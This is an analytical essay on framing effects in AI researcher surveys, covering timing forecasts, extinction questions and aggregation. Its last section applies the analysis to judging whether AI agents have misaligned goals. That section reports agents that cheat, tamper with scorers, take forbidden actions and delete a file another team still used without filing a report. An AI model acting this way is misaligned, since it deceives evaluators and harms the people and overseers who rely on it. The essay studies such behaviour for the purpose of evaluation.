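On this view, researchers have real beliefs and report them accurately, but two questions that look alike to the survey's organisers mean different things to the people answering them. Their answers may therefore differ without conflicting. A builder, for example, may expect her crew to finish every job on their list by May but not expect the family to move in until July, because the house must also pass an inspection that isn't on the list.

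If respondents treat high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as different events, they could sincerely expect HLMI by 2047 and FAOL by 2116, and neither date would need correcting. In the forum essay *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former AI Impacts employee notes that Adamczewski combined both sets of answers into a single forecast of 2073. On this view, the combined date doesn't forecast either event.

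### Jobs that include more than tasks

The former employee's best guess is that the gap comes from how people imagine a "task". The survey defines HLMI by "every task" but does not define "task". According to the former employee, Grace originally meant the word so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI could not arrive before FAOL. Respondents may instead have pictured something narrow, with clear instructions and a clear end, as some readers who commented on the 2023 results also suggested. A head teacher's tasks, for example, include drawing up the timetable and meeting parents, but she is also responsible for noticing problems that nobody has asked her to look into. Someone who doesn't count noticing such problems as a task can, without contradiction, expect machines to do all her tasks long before they can do her job.

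The narrow meaning of "task" is common in research on work. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* describes O*NET, an occupational database that many automation studies use. Tasks are the most detailed level at which O*NET describes work.

Another pair of answers from 2023 fits the narrow reading. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able, within 19 years, to take a research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They expected the job of AI researcher to take more than 27 years to become automatable. That job also includes choosing the question, supervising students and deciding which projects to drop. But the standards in the two questions also differ. A task counts as feasible if a well-funded lab could get AI to do it within a year, while a job counts as automatable only when machines do it better and more cheaply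 than people.

In one question that mentions both HLMI and professions, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and estimate how likely it is that machines will then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". Grace and colleagues report median answers of 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years. So researchers expected a delay before machines excelled at every profession, even with the definition of HLMI in front of them. Some of this delay may come from the word "vastly", since FAOL requires machines only to be better and cheaper. A 60% chance within 30 years suggests a much shorter delay than the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

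In the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues also suggest, from their experience testing the questions, that respondents may count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. FAOL would then require robots with skilful hands. This explanation fits poorly with respondents' expectations that the longest-lasting jobs would most often be in computing, mathematics and the sciences. They also expected AI researchers to keep their jobs longer than surgeons.

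The blogger thezvi argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that the two dates cannot both be meaningful. If machines do every task better than people in 2047, they also do AI research better, and it is hard to see why they would still be unable to do some jobs two generations later. On this argument, the HLMI date is roughly what researchers think, and the FAOL date is useful mainly for comparison with other similarly worded surveys.

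The objection is strong if respondents took "every task" literally. Under the narrow reading, machines in 2047 could carry out any research task they were assigned, while people still chose the tasks and combined the results. But a defender of this reading must explain why automating that remaining work would take another 69 years, with machines doing all the rest.

### Differences between the two sets of questions

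The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in more than their definitions. The table compares them as they appeared in the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, which began by asking each respondent about one or the other.

| Feature | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do better and more cheaply | Every task | Any occupation |
| Assumption about science | Continues without major negative disruption | None |
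| Questions that come first | None | Four named occupations, then a job likely to be among the last automated |
| Wording in the fixed-years format | How likely it is that HLMI "exists" | How likely it is that FAOL "will happen" |
| Instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption | Given once | Given twice |

**The assumption about science.** Only FAOL respondents have to allow for a war or other disaster that delays research, but they would have to be almost certain of one for this to explain the whole gap. The former employee points out that COVID did not set AI back by decades, and suspects that most people answering the FAOL question weren't thinking about disruption.

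**The questions about jobs.** FAOL arrives only when machines can do the very last job, so its date depends on the hardest one. Suppose a researcher thinks that each of ten difficult jobs has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them are automatable by then is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

A researcher who has just named a very difficult job is more likely to take such jobs into account than one who pictures typical work and answers 90%.

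Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggest that respondents based their FAOL answers on the job they had named. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two rounds, using averages that leave out the most extreme values. The 50% point moved about 32 years earlier for the last job and 38 years earlier for FAOL, but only 12 years earlier for HLMI. The evidence is weak because the first two estimates are very imprecise and distant dates tend to move by more years than near ones.

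Even if the earlier questions caused the gap, the HLMI and FAOL questions may have meant the same thing to respondents. "Every task" includes the hardest task. If naming a job only reminded the FAOL group of difficult cases that the HLMI group had forgotten, the gap is a framing effect. It reflects a difference in meaning only if the HLMI group understood "every task" as something like "every ordinary task".

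The former employee suggests that examples may have influenced the HLMI group too, because they first saw four narrow tasks that were easier than the occupations. But in the 2022 questionnaire, HLMI is the first of seven topics and the narrow tasks are the fifth. The gap in 2022 was 104 years, the largest of the three rounds, so it did not depend on seeing the tasks first. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, and examples may have played a larger part then.

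The FAOL question is about when machines "could be built" to do every job, whether or not anyone uses them. But "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, and "will happen" strengthens that impression. Respondents may have predicted when people will actually stop working, even though the questionnaire included two instructions not to. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility in the preprint. The journal version omits it but still lists other possible causes, such as the earlier questions about particular jobs.

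Full adoption could come much later than feasibility. thezvi concedes that the gap would make sense if researchers expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect someone somewhere to keep working. A single protected profession would be enough to delay full adoption indefinitely.

A commenter on *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* expects competition to keep the delay short. If a firm automates everything except its chief executive, that person slows every decision, and a rival that also automates the top job can drive the firm out of business. The commenter suspects that some respondents gave distant dates because they were resisting the thought of AI taking over. Automating all work would include automating political and strategic decisions, which conflicts with the common view of AI as a tool that people control. If the commenter is right, the FAOL dates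 partly express discomfort and are not just sincere forecasts of a different event.

### Percentages that fall or add up to 100%

Some respondents misread the question and so answer a different one. The percentages in a fixed-years answer are cumulative, so they should never fall from one date to the next. Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% has probably treated the dates as a partition and divided 100% among them.

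Misreading is harder to spot when the percentages rise. Someone who answers 20%, 30% and 50% may have divided 100% among the dates, but someone who understood the question could also give those answers. Analysts therefore removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had given falling percentages elsewhere. AI Impacts explains that the total in those cases suggested the same misunderstanding had continued.

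Grace and colleagues give these counts for all the timing questions together:

| Round | Answers checked | Removed because percentages fell | Removed because percentages added up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,218 from 711 people | 92 from 38 people | 27 from 16 people |
| 2023 | 17,793 from 2,752 people | 555 from 206 people | 117 from 67 people |

In 2023, falling percentages made up 3% of the answers, but 206 respondents (7%) gave at least one. If all 206 were in the fixed-years half of the sample, they made up about 15% of it. The true share is probably lower, because people can make a similar mistake in the fixed-probabilities format by naming an earlier year for 90% than for 10%.

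Another passage in the same paper's appendix gives different figures for 2023. It counts 196 people with falling percentages instead of 206, of whom 7, not 67, also gave answers adding up to 100%. Grace and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The figure of 67 fits better with the 117 answers removed for this reason, because each respondent saw at most about ten timing questions and seven people could have given at most about 70 answers.

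The order of the questions may have encouraged the mistake. In the 2022 questionnaire, respondents spread 100% over five outcomes of HLMI before they reached the narrow tasks, where they gave three percentages that didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The order can't explain mistakes on the HLMI timing question, which came earlier. Grace and colleagues also suspected that some people had misunderstood a question that wasn't about dates. When they asked how much less progress AI would have made with half the funding or half the researchers, they received more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. A respondent who thought that all the progress would still have happened might have written 100% instead of 0%.

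### Two formats with the same definition

Differences in meaning plausibly explain at least part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but they don't explain the gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats well. Both HLMI groups read the same definition and assumption about science. Researchers may disagree about what a task is, but random assignment should spread each interpretation evenly between the groups. Yet in 2023 the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was twice as long in the fixed-years format.

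Misread percentages could still account for some of this difference, since respondents who enter the chance for each period separately give probabilities that are too low for later dates. But this mistake does not affect the first date, because the chance that HLMI arrives during the first 10 years is the same as the chance that it has arrived by year 10. The two formats already differed there, as the fixed-years group's median answer for year 10 was 10%, while the other group's median reached 10% at year 5. Dividing a total of 100% among the dates would not explain the gap at year 10 either, since it would tend to raise a low first answer.

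The extinction questions are an intermediate case. Researchers gave a higher probability to extinction caused by loss of control over AI than to extinction caused by AI in general. Some may have taken the loss-of-control question to ask how likely extinction would be if people lost control. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 0.5 × 20% = 10%. If she assumes that control is already lost, she will answer 20%. The question does not tell respondents to assume this, and nobody knows how many did.

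### Asking the same people both questions

The survey randomly assigns each person a question about either HLMI or FAOL, so it can't show whether any one person would give different dates for the two. The former employee suggests asking some people about both. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they surveyed the same researchers twice, but they asked the same question each time.

In a fuller test, researchers would answer both questions in random order, see their two dates side by side, explain any difference, and have the chance to revise their answers. If the questions mean different things to them, most should keep two different dates and name something that separates the events, such as a responsibility that isn't a task. If the gap is a framing effect, many should notice a conflict and change one of the dates. Their first answers would need separate analysis, because people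 who see two similar questions may try to look consistent or may assume that the organisers wanted two different answers.

Written comments can help show what respondents had in mind. The 2022 questionnaire included an optional box where respondents could explain how they had interpreted the questions about HLMI and FAOL. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction, which suggests that not everyone took "extremely bad" to mean extinction.

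People can also invent a good reason for a difference after they notice it, so their explanations would not settle the matter. In a stronger test, the organisers would establish what respondents mean by a word before asking for any dates, for example by asking whether running a hospital counts as a task. If different meanings cause the gap, it should be large among people who say that running a hospital is not a task, and small or absent among those who say that it is. A gap of the same size in both groups would suggest that the way the questions are asked causes it.

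## The view that a real belief lies under a correctable bias

Someone who steps on a bathroom scale in heavy boots gets a reading that is too high. She still has a weight, though, and if she knows what the boots weigh she can work it out. On another view of framing effects, a researcher's belief is like the weight and the form of the question is like the boots. She has a probability for HLMI within 20 years and she understands what the organisers are asking, but the question pushes her answer up or down:

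answer = belief + bias of the question form + individual error.

The bias from a question's form affects everyone who gets that form. Individual error, which includes slips, rounding and stray thoughts, differs from person to person. If two forms bias answers in different directions, using both may give a better measurement than using either one.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1979), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, explored a version of this idea, treating a person's contradictory probabilities as imperfect readings of a consistent set underneath. Some psychologists now model the imperfection in detail. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) describes one such model, Bounded Log-Odds. In this model, the mind converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, fall without limit towards 0% and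 rise without limit towards 100%. It then limits the log-odds to a range, rescales them and combines the result with an anchor. The model has fitted several sets of behavioural data better than formulas with a fixed distortion.

A consistent distortion is partly reversible. If everyone's answer moves a fifth of the way towards some anchor, an analyst who knows the anchor can move the answers back. But the analyst can't recover values that were cut off, such as when one in a million and one in a billion are both reported as the same small percentage. Analysts of AI surveys also have a harder task than laboratory psychologists, who can often compare an answer with a probability they set themselves.

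### How analysts combine the answers

AI Impacts explains that after answers in early rounds of the Expert Survey proved sensitive to framing, the organisers kept every version of the questions in later rounds. For timing, Grace and colleagues average over the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats but report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski pools HLMI and FAOL as well, because he considers them two framings of the same question. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight.

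| Answers included | Type of average | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL midpoint of 2110 is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled 80% date in the table is odd because it is earlier than the 80% dates for both HLMI and FAOL. Pooling alone could not have caused this, because the mean of two curves always lies between them. The cause must be the switch from the mean to the median.

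Suppose five researchers give HLMI probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 80% for 2040. The mean is 20% and the median is 5%. For 2100 they give 20%, 85%, 95%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 80% and the median is 95%. The single 80% answer raises the mean for 2040 and the single 20% answer lowers the mean for 2100, but neither affects the median much. A median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than a mean curve. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations.

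The steeper curve makes researchers look more certain than they are. The pooled curve rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, yet the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the answers formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so any single number for those years describes a view that few respondents held.

Adamczewski had no proof that taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown that the two match under certain conditions.

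Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold change in one forecast hardly changes the result. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% or 100% forces the result to that extreme, and many respondents gave such answers. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme values and found that the ordinary mean roughly matched a version of the geometric mean that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. He considers that cap too drastic for a survey that asks about 10% and 90%.

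Pooling HLMI with FAOL moved the midpoint by 26 years, and the choice of curve family hardly matters by comparison. Adamczewski reports that his methods and the earlier ones give very similar 50% dates when HLMI and FAOL are kept apart, so little of the shift comes from the switch to medians.

Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL forecasts because he expects readers to remember only one date, and thinks publishing two lets them pick whichever suits them. To see which date people cite, he checked 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Six gave a date for HLMI alone, one gave dates for both, and the other 13 gave neither. Seven papers is a small sample, but it suggests that many readers never learn that the similar question about FAOL produced a date 69 years later.

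He also argues that anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to averaging the timing formats too. That doesn't quite follow, because the timing formats use the same definition of HLMI, whereas people disagree about whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If they are different events, 2073 is not a corrected estimate of when either will happen.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

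Suppose each respondent's probability for HLMI by some year contains an individual error with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that these errors are independent. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error of the mean is 30/√1,714, or about 0.7 points. Now suppose the wording of the question also lowers everyone's answer by 10 points. The mean is then about 10 points too low, and surveying another thousand people would not correct this bias.

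Individual errors may not be unrelated either, because AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same news. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine experts whose opinions depend on shared information. A standard formula shows how much the overlap can matter. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth only

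n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question are worth about 10.

Experts do sometimes err in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from one quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, so this result didn't settle the forecast, but the typical expert had clearly expected slower progress.

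Moving every forecast earlier would be the wrong way to correct for this. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 in the project's own survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These are also errors in what people believed. Even a perfect correction for framing would recover only what researchers think, so it would leave these errors in place.

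Averaging the results of two question formats gives a figure whose bias lies between theirs. In 2023 the estimated wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format, 34 years in the fixed-years format and 24 years with the two combined. Nobody has measured the underlying belief, so we can't tell whether the combined figure is the closest of the three to it.

| Underlying belief | Error of 17 years | Error of 34 years | Error of 24 years |
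|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 5 too late | 22 too late | 12 too late |
| 17 years | none | 17 too late | 7 too late |
| 24 years | 7 too early | 10 too late | none |
| 34 years | 17 too early | none | 10 too early |

The combined figure is exactly right only if the biases are equal and opposite, and whether they are equal depends on the scale. In the third row, the errors are unequal in years but equal as ratios, since 24 is about 1.4 times 17 and 34 is about 1.4 times 24. Averaging is a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which format is better, because the combined figure is never the worst of the three. But it doesn't correct the bias, since that would require knowing the size of at least one of the biases.

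The same problem affects conclusions that hold across several questions. AI Impacts calls it a robust finding that four differently worded questions about extinction or extremely bad outcomes all had medians of at least 5%. The finding is robust to the differences between those questions, but all four ask for percentages. If people struggle to express tiny risks as percentages, all four medians could be too high. The experiment in which members of the public switched from percentages to odds gives some reason to worry about this.

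Statisticians have more refined methods than averaging. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) develops a way to combine probabilities that contradict one another, and *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* (Bordley, 2009) deals with experts who divide up the possibilities in different ways. A simple way to repair a contradiction is to change the answers just enough to make them consistent. In 2023 the mean probability was 16.2% for extinction caused by AI and 19.4% for extinction caused by loss of control over AI, although the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The smallest repair, measured by squared changes, sets both to 17.8%. The result is consistent but hard to believe, because it implies that AI could cause extinction only through loss of control.

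### Testing a pull towards 50%

Correcting a bias requires a guess about how it distorts the answers, and some guesses can be checked against the published answers. A fixed-years question has two possible outcomes, so its ignorance prior is 50%. A pull towards 50% would make the probabilities too high for early years and too low for late ones.

The fixed-probabilities group can supply a rough comparison. Its medians for HLMI in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Drawing straight lines between these points gives

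- year 10: 10% + (5/15) × 40% ≈ 23%
- year 40: 50% + (20/30) × 40% ≈ 77%.

The table adds what the fixed-years group should have answered if it held these beliefs and felt a pull of 0.2 towards 50%.

| Year | Read across from the fixed-probabilities group | With a pull of 0.2 towards 50% | Fixed-years group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 29% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 50% |

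A pull towards 50% predicts the right direction for year 40 but the wrong one for year 10, where the actual answer was lower than 23% instead of higher. It also fails for year 20, because it cannot turn 50% into 30%. So the pull alone cannot explain the gap between the formats.

This is a rough inference from published medians, not a result from Grace and colleagues or Adamczewski. The medians come from two different groups and the straight lines are arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the lines. Half of the fixed-probabilities group had reached 10% by year 5, and half did not reach 50% before year 20, so the group's median for year 10 must be between 10% and 50%, whatever the shape of their curves. By the same reasoning, its median for year 40 must be between 50% and 90%. The fixed-years medians for those years, 10% and 50%, are at the bottom of these ranges. The fixed-years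 means of 18%, 35% and 55% are higher than the medians but still below the read-across figures.

A bias towards giving each period the same probability is no better an explanation. The three dates create four periods (up to year 10, years 10 to 20, years 20 to 40, and later or never), so equal shares would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. These are almost the same as the read-across figures, so this bias would hardly have changed the answers.

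The fixed-years answers look more like a general reduction than a pull towards 50%. The odds of HLMI are lower than in the read-across figures by a factor of about 2.7 at year 10, 2.3 at year 20 and 3.3 at year 40. Respondents who started from 0% and adjusted upwards too little would produce something like this. A bias in the other format would too, if people asked for years name dates that are too early. The read-across figures would then be too high, and the fixed-years answers could still contain a weak pull towards 50%. The comparison therefore rules out that pull only as the sole cause.

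A pull towards 50% works surprisingly well for a different subject. In the survey on AI systems with subjective experience, the AI researchers' fixed-probabilities curves averaged 26% for 2034, 52% for 2050 and 77% for 2100. A pull of 0.4 would turn these into 36%, 51% and 66%, close to the fixed-years averages of 36%, 49% and 66%. Part of the match at 2100 may be a coincidence, because the two formats handled the possibility of "never" differently. Still, researchers may well rely more on an even split when they have little idea how to judge the event. If so, analysts cannot estimate a correction on one question and apply it to another.

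### Whether thinking about AI helps

If ignorance strengthens a bias, people who have thought more about the subject should be less affected. The Expert Survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ranged from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (having a particular interest in the subject). "A lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views.

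Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it a little or very little. For an extremely good outcome, the shares were 41% and 68%, respectively. But another table in the same paper gives both groups a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10%, so the two tables cannot both be right. They also conflict on extremely good outcomes. The medians on the separate extinction questions, 9% and 5%, differ in the same direction as the 71% and 34% shares, but by much less.

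The higher probabilities given by people who have thought more about AI offer little support for the idea that thought weakens the pull of the list, even if worried people don't think about AI more. On the five-option question, the list pulls answers up towards 20%, so a weaker pull should lower the answers of people who have thought more, unless their beliefs are also more pessimistic. A more informative test would be whether the gap between the two timing formats is smaller among people who have thought more about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison.

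Respondents' citation counts and time in the field made little difference to their forecasts. Neither had a significant effect on the expected date of HLMI. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their current field.

Knowing how AI systems work is also a different skill from turning a belief into a probability. A weather forecaster who says 70% finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether they are well calibrated, meaning that it rained on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance. An AI researcher gets no such practice with HLMI, which can arrive only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that experts have no track record in predicting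 artificial general intelligence. Practice with probabilities is not a full defence either, since even professional decision analysts more than doubled an answer when the list of options changed.

Recent forecasting scores suggest that knowledge of the subject matters at least as much as forecasting skill. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The superforecasters may have adjusted since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, their median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Neither comparison tested whether experts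 or superforecasters are less swayed by changes in wording.

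## What the effects predict for judgments of AI behaviour given its goals

To judge whether an AI agent's behaviour is a sign of misaligned goals, an evaluator needs to estimate how likely the behaviour is if the agent's goals are misaligned and how likely it is if they are aligned. None of the surveys and experiments on timing formats, extinction questions or lists of options asked for these likelihoods, so any prediction about them is an extrapolation. The examples use invented beliefs and an invented strength for the pull towards giving each option an equal share of the probability.

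### Agents that cheat on tasks

An AI agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that satisfies a check on its work without doing the work properly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

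The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

That agent may have cared only about freeing the space, or it may have been trying to help and wrongly assumed that nobody needed the file. The cheating rate does not show which explanation is right. Gray Swan's figure of 62.8% estimates how often one particular system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheats in these scenarios. Nobody knows whether that system has aligned goals, so nobody knows whether the figure estimates the likelihood of cheating given aligned goals or given misaligned ones.

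Other evaluators also define cheating by what the agent does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules forbid. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that models wrote out an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, which suggests that they often treat a cheat as legitimate problem-solving. A written rationale is a better clue to a model's goals than a cheating rate, though it may not be the real cause of the behaviour.

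Cheating also depends heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in a first round with an empty record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most of that difference probably comes from what the agents saw rather than the goals they started with. An evaluator who says that a system with misaligned goals would cheat 30% of the time must therefore be assuming some setting, and another evaluator may assume a different one.

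Cheating can still be evidence about goals. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. That finding is a reason to expect a likelihood ratio above 1, but it isn't enough to determine the ratio for a particular cheat.

### The nearest survey question

The Expert Survey came closest to this subject in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043. For each trait, 649 to 667 researchers judged how likely it was that "at least some" state-of-the-art systems would have it. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance" (40–60%). There was no consensus on any trait.

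An answer about "at least some" systems says little about any one of them. Suppose there are 20 leading systems in 2043 and each has a 2.5% chance of seeking power, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is then

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the systems are so alike that either all of them seek power or none does, a 40% chance for the group means a 40% chance for each system. A 40% estimate for the group is therefore compatible with individual probabilities that differ by a factor of 16.

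The question also assumed nothing about the systems' goals, so the answers mix the two likelihoods together. For cheating, the overall probability is

P(cheats) = P(cheats | misaligned) × P(misaligned) + P(cheats | aligned) × P(aligned).

If a system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and the probability that it cheats is 30% if misaligned and 3% if aligned, the overall probability of cheating is 3% + 2.7% = 5.7%. The total would also be 5.7% if the two likelihoods were 57% and 0%, in which case a single cheat would prove misalignment, or if both were 5.7%, in which case a cheat would be no evidence of it.

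### How the list shrinks the evidence

Suppose an evaluator believes that an agent would cheat on a certain task with a probability of 30% if it has misaligned goals and 3% if it has aligned goals. The likelihood ratio is 10. A questionnaire now asks her for both probabilities on a list of options, and her answers follow the formula for partition dependence, based on the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. With a pull of w = 0.3 and a list that contains only "cheats" and "does not cheat", she answers

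- 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 1/2 = 36% for misaligned goals, and
- 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 1/2 = 17.1% for aligned goals.

The table adds a list of six options, only one of which is cheating. The last column gives the probability of misaligned goals after one instance of cheating, starting from a prior of 10%.

| List | Cheats if misaligned | Cheats if aligned | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misaligned goals |
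|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from the list | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |
| Two options | 36% | 17.1% | 2.1 | 19% |
| Six options | 26% | 7.1% | 3.7 | 29% |

Given her beliefs, the evaluator should think the agent is slightly more likely than not to be misaligned, but her answers on the two-option list imply that it probably isn't.

The ratio falls because the list adds the same number of percentage points to both answers. Multiplying 30% and 3% by 0.7 keeps their ratio at ten to one, but adding 15 points to each lowers it. The six-option list adds 5 points instead of 15, so it lowers the ratio less.

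Adding a fixed number of points matters most when the original numbers are small. In each row of the next table, the evaluator's beliefs have a ratio of 10.

| Belief if misaligned and if aligned | Ratio on two options | Ratio on six options |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 8% | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 30% and 3% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 3% and 0.3% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.3% and 0.03% | 1.01 | 1.04 |

For a cheat that even misaligned systems seldom attempt, the answers would make strong evidence look like almost no evidence. This is a serious problem if the most alarming cheats, such as switching off a monitor, are also among the rarest. The pull also limits how strong any evidence can appear. On a two-option list with w = 0.3, every answer falls between 15% and 85%, so the ratio can't exceed 5.7, even for something that every misaligned system does and no aligned system would do.

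A pull of 0.3 may be too strong, though a weaker one still matters. The decision analysts' answers fit a pull of about 0.25, Ding and Feldman mostly found weaker effects than the original experiments did, and some AI researchers seemed to feel no pull.

| Strength of the pull, w | Ratio on two options | Probability of misaligned goals | Ratio on six options | Probability of misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
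| 0 | 10 | 53% | 10 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 32% | 6.6 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% | 4.8 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 19% | 3.7 | 29% |

A pull of 0.1 would change the probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI by only a few points, but on a two-option list it would more than halve this likelihood ratio. Asking for a lower and an upper probability might not help, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found partition dependence in those answers too.

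The distortion is much smaller when the agent doesn't cheat. The evaluator believes the agent has a 70% chance of not cheating if its goals are misaligned and a 97% chance if they are aligned, a ratio of 0.72. On the two-option list she answers 64% and 82.9%, a ratio of 0.77. An evaluator affected by the list would therefore learn far too little when the agent cheats, but about as much as she should when it doesn't.

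### Lists that create evidence out of nothing

So far the same list has served for both hypotheses. In practice, someone who writes a question about misaligned goals may think of several ways to cheat, and someone who writes a question about aligned goals may think of several ways to behave well. The lists could look like this:

| Options if the agent has misaligned goals | Options if the agent has aligned goals |
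|---|---|
| Tampers with the scorer | Cheats |
| Reaches the goal in a way that undermines it | Does the task properly |
| Crosses a boundary | Does part of the task properly |
| Does the task properly | Reports that it has failed |
| Reports that it has failed | Asks for help |
| Asks for help | Asks what the user meant |

Each list covers roughly the same ground, but cheating makes up three of the six options on the left and one of the six on the right. Suppose an evaluator believes that the agent would cheat 20% of the time whatever its goals, so that cheating is not evidence of anything. With w = 0.3, she answers

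- 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 3/6 = 29% for misaligned goals, and
- 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1/6 = 19% for aligned goals.

The ratio is now 1.5, so one cheat raises the probability of misaligned goals from 10% to about 15%. If the lists were swapped, the same cheat would lower it to about 7%.

Errors of this size accumulate across judgments. Suppose the evaluator asks about five kinds of behaviour, all equally likely under both hypotheses, and uses similarly lopsided lists each time. If she sees all five and treats them as independent evidence, the combined ratio is 1.53⁵, or about 8.3. Her probability of misaligned goals then rises from 10% to 48%, when it should have stayed at 10%.

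Unequal lists can also hide the error caused by the pull towards equal shares. For the evaluator with beliefs of 30% and 3%, these two lists give answers of 36% and 7.1%, a ratio of 5.1. This is closer to her real ratio of 10 than the 3.7 she would produce if both lists had one cheating option out of six. The extra cheating options in the first list raise the ratio while the pull towards equal shares lowers it, but the two errors cannot be relied on to cancel.

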